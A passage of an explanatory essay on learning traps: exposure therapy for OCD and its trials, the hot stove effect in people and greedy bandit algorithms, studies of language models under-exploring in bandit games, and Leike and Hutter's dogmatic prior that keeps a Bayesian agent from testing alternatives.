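5. For eight more weeks they meet for 45 minutes to discuss any remaining symptoms, without new exposure exercises in the sessions.

This adds up to 40 hours with a therapist, not counting the two opening sessions. Many courses are shorter. *Management of obsessive-compulsive disorder in adults* (Abramowitz, Abramovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives 12 to 20 sessions as the usual range.

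The home visits address a problem from the animal experiments, that fear can return when the surroundings change. Unlike an animal blocked by a barrier or a sheet of glass, the woman could wash at any time, because the tap still works. Each hour she goes without washing is therefore closer to an animal staying unharmed with the exit open. However, the therapist has to trust her when she says that she didn't wash.

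### The 2005 trial

Foa and colleagues compared ERP with clomipramine, an older antidepressant that was then the best-studied drug for OCD. They randomly assigned 149 adults in Philadelphia, New York and Winnipeg to ERP, clomipramine, both together or a placebo pill, and 122 started treatment. After 12 weeks, evaluators who didn't know which treatment each patient had received rated the patients' improvement. Patients rated "much improved" or "very much improved" counted as responders.

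The evaluators also used the Yale-Brown Obsessive Compulsive Scale, which runs from 0 to 40. Patients needed at least 16 points to enter the trial. In *Response Versus Remission in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, Simpson, Huppert and colleagues (2006) later used the same data to count the patients with only minimal symptoms left, which they defined in one analysis as a score of 12 or less.

| Treatment | Started | Responded, of those who started | Responded, of those who finished | Average score before and after | Score of 12 or less, of those who started |
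|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ERP** | 29 | 62% | 86% | 24.6 to 11.0 | 52% |
| **Clomipramine** | 36 | 42% | 48% | 26.3 to 18.2 | 25% |
| **Both** | 31 | 70% | 79% | 25.4 to 10.5 | 58% |
| **Placebo** | 26 | 8% | 10% | 25.0 to 22.2 | 0% |

ERP lowered symptom scores more than clomipramine did, and adding the drug to ERP brought no detectable benefit. At the end, the average patient on clomipramine still had symptoms severe enough to qualify for the trial. The difference in response rates between ERP and clomipramine was less certain, because it was statistically significant only among patients who finished.

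These percentages leave out 27 people who withdrew after learning which treatment they would get, including eight of the 37 assigned to ERP. If we count everyone who withdrew as a failure, the response rate is 49 per cent for ERP, 32 per cent for clomipramine, 64 per cent for both and 6 per cent for placebo. The treatments still rank in the same order.

The groups also got very different amounts of attention. Patients taking pills saw a psychiatrist for half an hour a week, about six hours in total. Foa and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for some of the difference, but cite other trials in which ERP did better than treatments with the same amount of therapist time.

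The psychiatrists also encouraged the patients taking pills to face the situations they feared and resist their rituals, though without a systematic programme or homework. Only two of the 26 patients on placebo responded. Advice to stop avoiding therefore seems to do little by itself, even when given weekly.

*Post-treatment effects of exposure therapy and clomipramine in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2004) followed responders from the trial for 12 weeks after treatment ended. Four of the 33 who had received ERP, with or without the drug, relapsed, compared with five of the 11 who had taken clomipramine alone. The numbers are small, and because only responders took part, the groups were no longer strictly random. The result is still plausible, because stopping a drug removes its effect, while a patient may keep what she learned from not washing.

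### How many people does it help?

Abramowitz and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that combined the results of 30 studies. ERP had an effect size of 0.97 against placebo conditions, meaning that the difference between the groups' average scores was 0.97 times the spread of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average ERP patient did better than about 83 per cent of the placebo group. Against active treatments such as stress management, the effect size was 0.37, so the average ERP patient did better than about 64 per cent of those patients.

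A meta-analysis of 48 trials found an average effect of 1.14, but for psychological treatments in general. The effect was no longer significant among trials at low risk of bias, or at follow-ups between three and twelve months. Other evidence on durability is more favorable. In a recent trial that Abramowitz and colleagues describe, the average score of 28 ERP patients fell from 25.3 to 11.4 and was 10.9 six months later.

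Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive cognitive behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, reviewed 14 trials, with 786 patients, of courses that provided at least 12 hours of mainly ERP-based therapy within six weeks. The effect was very large (1.74) compared with waiting lists and other minimal treatment. Compared with other psychological treatments, including ordinary weekly therapy, it was 0.17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low to very low. Patients know whether they are getting therapy, and those on a waiting list have little reason to report feeling better, which may inflate the larger effect.

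Reid, Laws and colleagues, in *Cognitive Behavioural Therapy with Exposure and Response Prevention*, found that the reported benefit was strongly linked to researchers' allegiance to the treatment. This could reflect bias, or researchers who favour the treatment may deliver it more skilfully. In either case, an ordinary clinic may get weaker results than a specialist centre.

The trials also included only patients who had agreed to take part. Foa and colleagues screened 833 people. Of those who might have qualified, 54 declined because they didn't want ERP and 56 because they didn't want clomipramine. *Dropout rates in exposure with response prevention for obsessive-compulsive disorder* estimated that 14.7 per cent of patients who start ERP drop out, about the same as in other treatments. Its estimate that 4 per cent refuse ERP came from only two studies. A wider review of 123 studies of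 cognitive-behavioural therapy for OCD estimated that 15.6 per cent of eligible patients refused treatment and 15.9 per cent of those who started dropped out.

On the wider figures, about 84 of every 100 people offered therapy would start it and 71 would finish. Abramowitz and colleagues say that about 20 per cent of patients don't respond to ERP. If that rate applies to those who finish, roughly 57 of the original 100 would improve substantially, though many of them would still have symptoms. In the 2005 trial, only 24 per cent of patients who started ERP reached a score of 7 or less, the strictest definition of remission that Simpson and colleagues used.

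ERP can also help when a drug hasn't worked well enough. Medical News Today reported on a 2013 trial, led by Helen Blair Simpson, of 100 patients who still had symptoms while taking an antidepressant. Of those who added ERP, 80 per cent responded, compared with 23 per cent for the antipsychotic risperidone and 15 per cent for placebo. Symptoms fell to a minimal level in 43 per cent of the ERP patients. There is less evidence on what to do after treatment fails in young people. *CBT and pharmacotherapy after nonresponse for anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorders in youth* found five randomised trials, which were too different to combine.

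### Does the fear have to fall during the session?

In *Emotional Processing of Fear* (1986), an influential explanation of exposure, Edna Foa and Michael Kozak proposed that memory stores a fear as a network linking the feared thing, the person's reactions to it and what both of them mean. Therapy has to activate the network by arousing the fear, then provide information that contradicts it. If this works, the fear rises at the start of a session, declines before the end, which psychologists call *habituation*, and starts lower next time. A therapist who accepts this explanation will work up gradually from easier situations and keep the patient in each one until the fear declines.

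Michelle Craske and her colleagues developed the main alternative, *inhibitory learning*, from research on extinction. As in Bouton's account, the patient learns that floors are safe, and this competes with the old fear. This learning depends on the patient expecting something bad that then doesn't happen. The fear doesn't need to fall during the session.

A session on this model starts with a specific prediction. The woman who fears the floor might predict that if she touches it and doesn't wash, she has an 80 per cent chance of vomiting by the next evening. She touches it and doesn't wash until then, even if her fear fades after ten minutes. She and the therapist then compare the result with the prediction. Therapists may also vary the place and order of the exercises so that the new learning carries over to other situations.

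Some of this follows from the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Suppose earlier sessions have reduced her fear of the floor and her fear of used tissues to a strength of 0.5 each, and the learning rate is 0.2. Touching only the floor lowers that fear by 0.1. Touching both at once lowers each fear by 0.2, twice as much, because the total expectation is then 1.

#### Comparing the two designs

Krypotos and colleagues cite studies in which ending a session while people were still frightened made little difference. These results count against emotional processing theory, but they don't establish that sessions designed around predictions work better.

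*Challenging the traditional assumption of a fear hierarchy in exposure therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Kircanski et al., 2012) compared two orders of exposure in volunteers with contamination fears. Some faced the things they feared in the usual graded order and others in a mixed order, and the two groups improved about equally. *Is the hierarchy necessary?* (Jacoby et al., 2019) compared gradual with variable exposure for unwanted obsessional thoughts, and neither was clearly better. Small experiments like these can miss a modest advantage, but a therapist can't yet promise that a harder, less predictable course will produce a better result.

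Other evidence for the newer approach is mostly preliminary. *A scoping review investigating the use of exposure* found 22 studies of ways to improve exposure in young people, 20 of them with university students. Only the two studies on the timing of sleep had replicated findings. In *Exposure therapy tailored to inhibitory learning principles in a naturalistic setting*, Kühne, Hobrecker and colleagues (2024) treated 21 people with OCD using a course designed around inhibitory learning. Their symptoms fell greatly over 20 sessions, although some patients reported negative effects. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the new design was better than the old one. Abramowitz and colleagues count it as the only completed trial of this approach in OCD, with another under way.

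#### Predictions that nobody can check

The inhibitory learning account also runs into difficulty when the patient predicts an unlikely or distant harm. If the woman thinks touching the floor makes illness almost certain by tomorrow, one touch is a strong test. But if she thinks one touch in every 100 causes a serious illness, then by Bayes' rule, 15 touches without illness would reduce the odds that she is right by only 14 per cent. If she fears a cancer that takes 20 years to develop, the therapy will end long before she can find out whether she was right.

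Berg, Webler and colleagues (2024) write in *Extinction and beyond* that their clinic commonly treats OCD patients successfully even when exposure can't disprove some or all of what the patients fear. This is clinical experience, not a controlled trial, but it suggests that the therapy does more than test predictions about the world.

Exposure may work because patients learn that they can bear the distress. A patient who is sure that the anxiety will be unbearable or last all day can be proved wrong in a single afternoon. *Mechanisms of exposure and response prevention in obsessive-compulsive disorder* measured how far patients' distress differed from what they had expected, and found that larger differences went with better short-term results. The study didn't measure whether the feared events occurred, and a correlation can't show that the surprise caused the improvement. Fear might also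 wear off with repetition (habituation) without much change in the patient's estimate of the danger.

### Should patients give up every precaution?

Safety behaviours are things a fearful person does to ward off harm, and can include carrying disinfectant wipes, keeping a phone within reach or bringing a trusted companion. Therapists commonly ask patients to give up these behaviours. *Utilisation and predictors of use of exposure therapy*, a survey of Australian psychologists, found that eliminating avoidance and safety behaviours was among the three techniques they used most often for anxiety disorders, OCD and post-traumatic stress disorder alike.

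The main reason for this is protection from extinction, in which the patient credits the precaution with keeping her safe. Powers, Smits and Telch (2004), in *Disentangling the Effects of Safety-Behavior Utilization and Safety-Behavior Availability During Exposure-Based Treatment*, tested this explanation with people who feared enclosed spaces. Nearly all who had exposure without safety aids did well, compared with fewer than half of those who used them. People who had the aids available but didn't use them did about as badly as those who used them.

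That last result fits poorly with the idea that staying unharmed while the exit is open is especially informative. A person who sits in a small chamber with a safety aid within reach may conclude that she was safe because she could have used it.

*Optimising Exposure for Children and Adolescents with Anxiety, OCD and PTSD* describes a study in which researchers watched recordings of children's exposure sessions and noted precautions such as checking for exits, using hand sanitiser or repeatedly asking for reassurance. Children who took more precautions had a smaller reduction in anxiety. The precautions may not be the cause, because the most frightened children may have both taken more of them and been harder to treat.

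In *Safety behaviour: A reconsideration*, Rachman, Radomsky and Shafran (2008) argued instead that using precautions carefully, especially early in treatment, could make exposure easier to accept without making it ineffective. This matters because some patients quit when they dislike exposure, as did five of the eight who dropped out of ERP in the 2005 trial.

In a later experiment, *Reducing contamination by exposure plus safety behaviour* (2011), Rachman and colleagues asked people with contamination fears to touch a contaminated object repeatedly. One group cleaned their hands with a wipe after each touch, and the other didn't. Feelings of contamination, fear and disgust fell by similar amounts in both groups. Sy and colleagues (2011) also failed to reproduce the harmful effect of safety aids in people with claustrophobia. Meulders and colleagues (2016) combined the available experiments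 in *The use of safety-seeking behavior in exposure-based treatments for fear and anxiety* and found no clear advantage to either removing precautions or allowing them.

Part of the disagreement may depend on how well people think a precaution works. Suppose a patient believes that, if the floor is dangerous, touching it will make her ill 90 per cent of the time. If she touches it without wiping and stays well, her odds that it is dangerous should fall to a tenth of what they were. If she thinks wiping lowers the chance of illness to 30 per cent, touching it, wiping and staying well should cut the odds only to seven-tenths. She would need about seven touches with wiping to learn as much as she would from one without. If she thinks wiping makes her completely safe, she will learn nothing about the danger from touches with wiping, however many she makes.

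A patient who is willing to do 20 touches with wipes but none without them will therefore learn more if the therapist allows the wipes, as long as she doesn't trust them completely. A patient who would agree to either should leave the wipes out. This reasoning treats the precaution as slowing learning, and the therapist can remove it once the patient is less afraid. The practical question depends on how many patients accept therapy only because they can keep a precaution, and that number is still missing here.

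### What a patient has that a rat doesn't

Foa and colleagues' patients gave written consent and could leave, whereas a rat on a grid with the ledge removed has to stay. This limits how hard a therapist can push, and it means the results describe people who were willing to try. *When Attempts to Help Backfire* lists ways therapists make children more willing, including building trust and increasing the difficulty in small steps. It warns that stopping an exercise because a child is distressed could confirm the child's belief that the situation was dangerous. It found no research on direct harm from exposure in childhood anxiety treatment, but notes that psychotherapy studies have often monitored harm poorly.

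A patient's willingness still matters after they agree to start treatment. Abramowitz and colleagues report that patients who follow the instructions less closely, both in facing what they fear and in resisting the ritual, do worse in the short and long term. In the animal experiments a barrier blocks the response for every rat, but patients have to stop themselves from performing the ritual, often while alone at home.

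People can also learn from what others tell them. Volunteers in the shock experiments often stopped avoiding as soon as an experimenter disconnected the electrode, and a therapist can tell a patient that touching a floor is very unlikely to cause serious illness. Suppose the patient thinks a therapist is ten times more likely to say this if it's true than if it's false. By Bayes' rule, hearing it once should reduce the odds she gives to danger as much as one unharmed touch in the example above.

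Hearing the therapist's reassurance again adds very little, because she would say the same thing whether or not she had been right the first time, whereas touching the feared object again is a new test. This may be why repeatedly asking for reassurance doesn't cure people, and asking can itself become a safety behaviour. The patient may also decide that a situation is safe only when the therapist has approved it, much as a dog might learn that it is safe only behind the glass. Homework lets the patient find out what happens when nobody is there to approve.

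The two accounts of exposure differ on when the therapist should offer this reassurance. If surprise drives learning, telling the patient beforehand that she'll be fine makes her expect less harm, so she learns less from the exercise. If evidence adds up in the Bayesian way, she can benefit from both the reassurance and the exercise. Without some reassurance, a frightened patient may also refuse to touch the floor at all, and then she can't be surprised by the outcome.

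The therapist can promise that touching the floor and not washing for an hour is safe because many people have done it without harm. An experimenter who keeps a rat on the grid can be even more certain, because they have switched off the current. In both cases, someone other than the frightened learner has good reason to think the test is safe.

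## Do learners get trapped the same way without any shock?

Learners can get trapped by experiences much milder than a shock. Someone who has one bad dinner at a new restaurant and never goes back won't find out that the regular cook was away that night. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one.

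### A bad first draw

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two options. The safe option always gives a reward of 0. The risky option gives +3 or −1 with equal chance, so it is worth +1 on average, but the learner doesn't know this. After trying the risky option once, it always picks whichever option has the higher average so far, and stays with the risky one if they tie.

Half of all such learners draw −1 on their first try. Their average for the risky option is then −1, so they choose the safe one and learn nothing more about the risky one. Because the average never changes, they keep choosing the safe option. After 100 turns they have a total of −1, whereas they could have expected about 100 points from choosing the risky option every time.

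The other half draw +3 and keep choosing the option. Most of them learn that it is worth about +1, but roughly 9 per cent eventually have a run of losses that takes their average below 0, and they quit too. In total, about 54 per cent of the learners permanently avoid the better option.

The same rule works well when the risky option is a bad one. For example, an option that pays +1 or −3 with equal chance loses 1 on average. Half the learners draw +1 first and overvalue the option, so they choose it again and soon run into losses. A learner with fewer than three wins quits after its first loss, and in the long run every learner quits.

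Learners tend to correct an overestimate of an option because they keep choosing it, but an underestimate can persist because they avoid the option and miss the evidence that would correct it. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extends this to learners that choose a poor-looking option less often instead of dropping it. They can still correct a low estimate, but they get fewer chances.

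Denrell and March offered the effect as an alternative to the usual explanation that people and organisations avoid risk and resist change because of cautious characters or cultures. The learner in the example doesn't dislike risk, since it only compares averages. But it would never have abandoned an option that gave +1 every time, so an observer who saw it drop variable options would conclude that it was risk-averse.

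Fewer learners get trapped when they make more tries at the start. If every learner had to try the good risky option twice before comparing averages, a quarter of them would have a negative average for it. With four tries, one in 16 would.

The dog was right to expect a shock until someone disconnected the current, but the learner's low estimate of the risky option was never correct. The learner also has less to lose by testing. The dog in the two-hypothesis example had good reason not to risk a shock, but the learner can lose at most 1 point by trying the risky option again, and may have 99 turns left in which to benefit.

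### Good beans and bad beans

Fazio, Eiser and Shook, in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004), tested this in people with a computer game. In their first experiment, 88 students had to survive on a planet where the only food was beans. They started with 100 units of energy and lost one on every trial. The beans varied in shape and number of speckles, and eating one either added 10 units or took away 10. Students could learn a bean's effect only by eating it. Each of 36 beans appeared three times, and the students earned 5 cents for every unit of energy left at the end.

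Afterwards the players classified beans as good or bad without feedback. They got 77 per cent of the bad beans right but only 61 per cent of the good ones, where guessing would give 50 per cent. During the game they had learned to eat fewer and fewer of the bad beans, but the share of good beans they ate hardly changed.

A second experiment, which analysed data from 208 students, tested whether they learned more about bad beans because they got no feedback on the beans they rejected or because they paid more attention to losses than to gains. Half of the students saw a bean's value only if they accepted it. The other half also saw the value of each bean they rejected. If attention to losses were the cause, both groups should have learned more about the bad beans than the good ones. Only the first group did, and the second learned about both equally well. The extra feedback changed which mistakes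 students made but didn't make them more accurate overall.

Missing feedback doesn't explain all of the students' caution, though. When judging beans they had never seen, both groups leaned towards calling them bad.

Another of the experiments varied the points students could gain or lose. When good beans gave 10 points and bad ones took away 2, students accepted 73 per cent of the beans they were offered. When good beans gave 2 points and bad ones took away 10, they accepted 63 per cent, and the gap between what they learned about bad and good beans was much larger. Severe harm therefore isn't necessary for this kind of trap, but it makes the trap worse by discouraging people from testing.

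The game was short, and students had to call every bean either good or bad. They may have called some good beans bad because they were unsure and chose to be careful, rather than because they firmly believed the beans were bad.

### Avoiding half the bees

Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, looked for what they call *learning traps*, false beliefs that persist even after a lot of experience. Participants saw a series of bees and chose whether to approach each one. Approaching a friendly bee earned a point, and approaching a dangerous one lost points. Whether a bee was dangerous depended on a combination of two features.

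Suppose only large, striped bees are dangerous, and all four combinations of size (large or small) and pattern (striped or plain) are equally common. Someone who has been stung a few times may notice the stripes and decide to avoid all striped bees.

| Bee | If approached | What a person who avoids stripes learns |
|---|---|---|
| **Large, striped** | Loses points | Nothing |
| **Small, striped** | Gains a point | Nothing |
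| **Large, plain** | Gains a point | That it is friendly |
| **Small, plain** | Gains a point | That it is friendly |

This person misses a third of the available points, though they seem to have mastered the game. They are never stung again and gain a point from every bee they approach. Approaching the small striped bees would show them that their rule is wrong, but following it keeps them away from those bees.

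About 45 per cent of Rich and Gureckis's participants settled on a rule that used only one feature, and only about 20 per cent learned the correct rule. The one-feature rule came from selective attention, which normally makes learning easier. Once people stop attending to a bee's size, they have no reason to wonder whether small striped bees are different.

Rich and Gureckis tried several interventions that they expected to help, but people still fell into the trap. The remedy that works best, used in the bean experiments, is to show people the result of every option, including the ones they turn down. Hayes, Young and colleagues also report in *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* that this full feedback makes the trap less likely. But it works by giving people evidence that their own choices would have hidden, and outside the laboratory, someone who skips a party doesn't learn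 how it would have gone.

More frequent losses also seem to help people avoid the trap. *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (2021) replicated the trap and found fewer people fell into it when dangerous items were common, even when the experimenters told them how common they were. Perhaps frequent losses keep people looking for what the losses have in common, when they would otherwise accept the first rule that works.

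*Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* used a similar approach-or-avoid task and found that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and understood the task better. But a child who keeps checking also runs into the bad outcome more often.

### What happens to a greedy program

Computer scientists study the same problem as a *multi-armed bandit*, named after the slot machine. A program repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only the reward from the arm it picked. Its *regret* is how much less reward it gets than it would have by always picking the best arm. A *greedy* program always picks the arm with the best average reward so far, as the learner in the hot stove example does.

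Suppose one arm succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, and a greedy program starts by trying each once. There is a 20 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.5) that the better arm fails and the worse one succeeds. The better arm then has an average of 0, while the worse arm's average will always stay above 0 because of its first success, so the program will never try the better arm again. It can also get stuck in other ways, so the full risk is higher than 20 per cent.

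More data at the start doesn't fully solve this. The chance that the better arm fails on all of its first ten tries is only about one in 10,000, but a greedy program can get stuck if that arm's early results are just slightly worse than the other's. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proved that when the two arms are close in quality, the chance that a greedy program never picks the better one is at least proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of starting tries of each arm. Quadrupling the starting data only halves this minimum. Since a stuck program loses a little on every round, its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

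The proof covers much more than greedy programs. A learner can allow for uncertainty by valuing an arm anywhere within a range around its average:

average − √(η/n) ≤ value ≤ average + √(η/n)

Here n is the number of times the learner has tried the arm, and η (eta) sets the width of the range. A greedy learner has an η of 0, an optimist uses the top of the range, and a pessimist uses the bottom. Banihashem and colleagues showed that any learner with a fixed η has some chance of never picking the better arm again. For optimists, this chance can shrink exponentially as η grows, but it doesn't reach 0. Pessimism doesn't help, because the guaranteed minimum chance of this failure is about the same for pessimists as for greedy learners, however pessimistic they are.

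Standard bandit algorithms avoid the trap by being more optimistic than this. UCB1 uses the top of the range and lets η grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. For an arm tried 16 times, an η of 1 adds 0.25 to the average. If the program will run for 10,000 rounds, an η equal to the natural logarithm of 10,000 adds 0.76, which is enough to make it retry most arms that had a bad start. Thompson sampling, also standard, picks each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the data, so an arm that has done badly still gets an occasional try.

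Banihashem and colleagues considered customers who read all the earlier reviews, choose one of two products and leave a review themselves. Nobody buys a product just to inform later customers, so a good product with poor early reviews may never recover. Customers as a group do much better if even a small share of them are optimists, because everyone else can read the optimists' reviews.

Greedy learners do well in some other situations, such as when many options are nearly as good as the best, or when people's circumstances differ enough that they try different options anyway. The result for two arms also assumes that trying one arm tells the learner nothing about the other. But it shows that a learner can get stuck without any fear, and that a little extra exploration doesn't always get it unstuck.

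### Do language models give up too soon?

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can play a bandit game by reading a record of its past choices and their results and naming its next choice. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4, GPT-5 and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, choose which of two other models would answer arithmetic questions. One answered correctly 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. Each of the three choosing models played 30 games of 50 rounds.

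In many games, a model chose the same partner almost every time after the first few rounds, and often this was the worse partner. A UCB algorithm playing the same game mostly settled on the better one. The loss was small, since always choosing the worse partner gives about five fewer correct answers in 50. Fifty rounds are also too few to reliably tell a partner who is right 60 per cent of the time from one who is right 50 per cent of the time, so even a careful learner would sometimes choose wrongly. The models' behaviour resembles the hot stove effect because they stopped checking the other partner so early.

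*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) likewise found that models often committed early to worse options when they weren't told to explore. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models to assign tasks to members of invented groups with equal ability. The models came to favour some groups for some tasks, and divided the work more unequally than people did. The bias was stronger in newer and larger models. A few early successes may be enough to produce it if the model keeps choosing the group that succeeded and never sees what the others could do.

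Language models may also be slow to detect change. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) used a game with four options whose payoffs changed over time. People had the lowest regret. Language models and standard algorithms did much worse and tended to commit too early to certain options.

Training a model on bandit games can make this worse even as its scores improve. In a *suffix failure*, a player never picks the best option from some round onwards. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that in 300-round games, trained models had lower regret than the untrained model but more suffix failures. In a given game, a trained model tended to pick the best option either nearly always or very rarely.

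*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) comes closer to testing how a model responds to bad results. The researchers trained small models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games played by a Bayesian player, then trained them further by rewarding successful outcomes. Before the reward training, the models switched away from a failing approach about as often as the Bayesian player would. Afterwards, they switched more where switching helped and less where it didn't. The study measured when a model leaves an option, but a hot stove test would also need to measure whether it comes back.

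Models that use tools can have the opposite problem. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models tended to repeat a tool call they had just seen fail, mostly because they copied it from the text in front of them. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), models that had judged a source's results useless five times in a row still rarely stopped searching to give an answer.

None of these studies gives the better option bad results at the start and then measures whether the model ever returns to it, so they don't show how strong the hot stove effect is in language models. An experimenter could test this by writing the first few rounds of the record. In some games the better option would fail three times in those rounds, and in others it would succeed three times. The record would show each option chosen the same number of times in both kinds of game. The model would then play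 on for a few hundred rounds.

The design would also have to control for copying, since a model that has mostly chosen one partner may keep choosing it just because that partner's name appears most often in the record, whatever the results were. So the experimenter should vary how often each option appears in the early record while keeping its success rate fixed. If the model's later choices follow the early results, it is avoiding options that looked bad, but if they follow the early counts, it is repeating itself, which is closer to the habit explanation of why the dogs kept jumping.

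## Can a disaster warning hold a Bayesian agent that never tests it?

A greedy learner is prone to the hot stove effect because it ignores how little it knows. A Bayesian agent keeps every hypothesis that the evidence allows, and it will try an unfamiliar option if the information is worth the expected loss. This is often enough to end mistaken avoidance, but a hypothesis of the right form can keep the agent from ever testing the option.

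At each step, the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a full description of how the world responds, giving the probability of every observation and reward for any action the agent might take. The agent starts with a weight on each hypothesis (its *prior*) and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Its overall prediction, called a *mixture*, is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

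A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. Its value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the average reward the agent expects from following it, with later rewards counting for less. The agent picks the policy with the highest value under its mixture. The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. Its hypotheses include every world that a computer program could simulate. No computer can run AIXI, so researchers use it as an ideal to reason about.

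### What the agent learns from its own path

Suppose an agent has always taken the left of two corridors. Each trip gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The agent starts with three equally weighted hypotheses about how often each corridor gives a 1. After 100 trips to the left, it has received a 1 on 60 of them.

| Hypothesis | Left pays | Right pays | Weight at the start | Weight after 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
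| **A** | 60% | 10% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| **B** | 60% | 90% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| **C** | 30% | 90% | 0.33 | Almost 0 |

The trips have all but ruled out C, which was wrong about the left corridor. The agent now knows what reward the left corridor gives. But A and B gave the same probability to everything that happened, so the agent still can't tell which of them is right about the other corridor.

Hutter proved a general version of this. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that AIXI learns *on-policy*, meaning that its estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value while it follows that policy, but its estimates for actions it doesn't take generally need not. Similarly, the dog that jumps on every trial learns exactly what jumping brings, but need not learn what staying would bring.

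In the corridor example, a patient agent would soon try the right side. It has an even chance of finding a corridor that gives a reward 90 per cent of the time, and a failed test would mean only a few poor trips. Only a hypothesis in which one test ruins everything afterwards could keep the agent out.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter constructed such a hypothesis. They start with any policy P that a program could carry out, however foolish, and any ordinary mixture M. They then add a disaster warning, a hypothesis that behaves in two ways:

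- As long as every action so far has been the one P prescribes, the warning makes the same predictions as M.
- From the first departure onwards, it predicts a reward of 0 at every step, forever. Leike and Hutter call this "hell".

The new prior combines the warning and M in the ratio 1 to ε (epsilon), where ε is a small positive number. The warning has weight 1/(1 + ε) and M has weight ε/(1 + ε), which are 0.952 and 0.048 when ε = 0.05. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*, and they prove in four steps that the agent will follow P for as long as P's expected reward under M is more than ε.

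1. While the agent follows P, the warning and M give the same probability to everything it observes. The ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore 1, and the warning's weight is still 0.952 after a million steps.
2. The warning and M also agree about what P will earn in future, so adding the warning doesn't change the value of P. If M expects P to earn 0.3, the agent does too.
3. If the agent departs from P, the warning predicts 0 and M predicts at most 1. Weighting the two gives

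 value of departing ≤ 1/(1 + ε) × 0 + ε/(1 + ε) × 1 = ε/(1 + ε)

 which is 0.048 when ε is 0.05.
4. This limit is always below ε. If P promises more than ε, following P is better than any departure, and the same comparison applies at the next step.

The loss can be very large. Suppose P earns 0.06 and, under M, a single departure is certain to lead to a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The agent still values the departure at only 0.048, so it stays with P and gives up 94 per cent of the reward it could have earned.

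The warning survives because it copies the whole mixture M, so its predictions about P change with the evidence as M's do. A warning with a fixed prediction, such as that P always earns exactly 0.5, would be ruled out by the first reward of any other size. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gets the same effect by giving each ordinary hypothesis a twin that makes the same predictions while the agent follows P, but predicts hell after a departure. As long as the agent follows P, evidence can raise or lower the weight of a pair, but it can't change the twins' weights relative to each other. The warnings in that version start with a total weight of 1 − ε, which is 0.95 when ε = 0.05.

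The warning needs less weight when P earns more. Departing from P is worth at most 1 minus the warning's weight, so if P earns 0.9, a weight just over 0.1 is enough to keep the agent on P, even if departing is certain to earn the maximum under M.

#### What the agent can be stuck with

In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent predicts a sequence of binary digits and earns 1 for each correct guess. If P guesses only every third digit correctly, it earns about a third of the maximum. Guessing at random would earn half, but a third is well above 0.05, so the agent keeps following P. A dogmatic prior can also keep an agent on any bandit arm, or in any loop of actions, that gives a reward above zero.

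They also show that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, a suitable prior brings AIXI's performance arbitrarily close to that policy's in every environment. AIXI still does the best it can by its own beliefs, so any poor performance comes from the prior.

#### Is the prior too contrived to matter?

Leike and Hutter say that the dogmatic prior should be considered unnatural, but there is no agreed definition of a natural prior. AIXI's usual prior favours short programs, halving a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of length. A warning about a complicated policy has to describe that policy, so it would normally start with very little weight.

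An even-handed prior would also include the opposite hypothesis, that any departure from P brings a reward of 1 forever, which is about as easy to describe as the warning. If the two had equal weights, the promised reward would offset the warning, and the agent would often have good reason to test them. The dogmatic prior keeps the agent following P because it puts far more weight on the warning.

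### When the agent breaks away

The agent leaves P when P's expected reward is low enough, because it then has little to lose. If P really earns almost nothing, the agent will learn this by following P, and M's estimate of P's reward will fall below ε, which makes leaving worth the risk. Any reward above 0 after it leaves refutes the warning at once, because the warning gave that outcome zero probability. If P is mediocre, however, the agent may follow it forever.

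A very short horizon can also free the agent. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at predicting a sequence if it cares only about the next reward, because it is then "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". Suppose M has learned the sequence well enough to be 99 per cent sure that P's next guess is wrong. Under the theorem, an agent that looks one step ahead values following P at 0.01 and making the other guess at 0.048 × 0.99, or about 0.047. It therefore makes the other guess and probably finds out that the warning was false. An agent with a longer view would still count on P's later successes and keep following P.

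This works only because P's expected reward on the next step is sometimes zero. If P means pulling an arm whose average reward is always 0.5, even an agent that looks one step ahead will stay with it, because 0.5 is far more than 0.048.

Another exception depends on which worlds the agent thinks possible. A permanent hell is ruled out if the agent considers only worlds with a finite number of situations, where it can always get from any situation to any other. Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent with these hypotheses learns to act optimally, as long as it looks further and further ahead over time. If its horizon stays bounded, a dogmatic prior can still keep it from ever testing the warning, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, because a punishment that outlasts the horizon is as bad for that agent as one that never ends.

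### Stopping without a disaster warning

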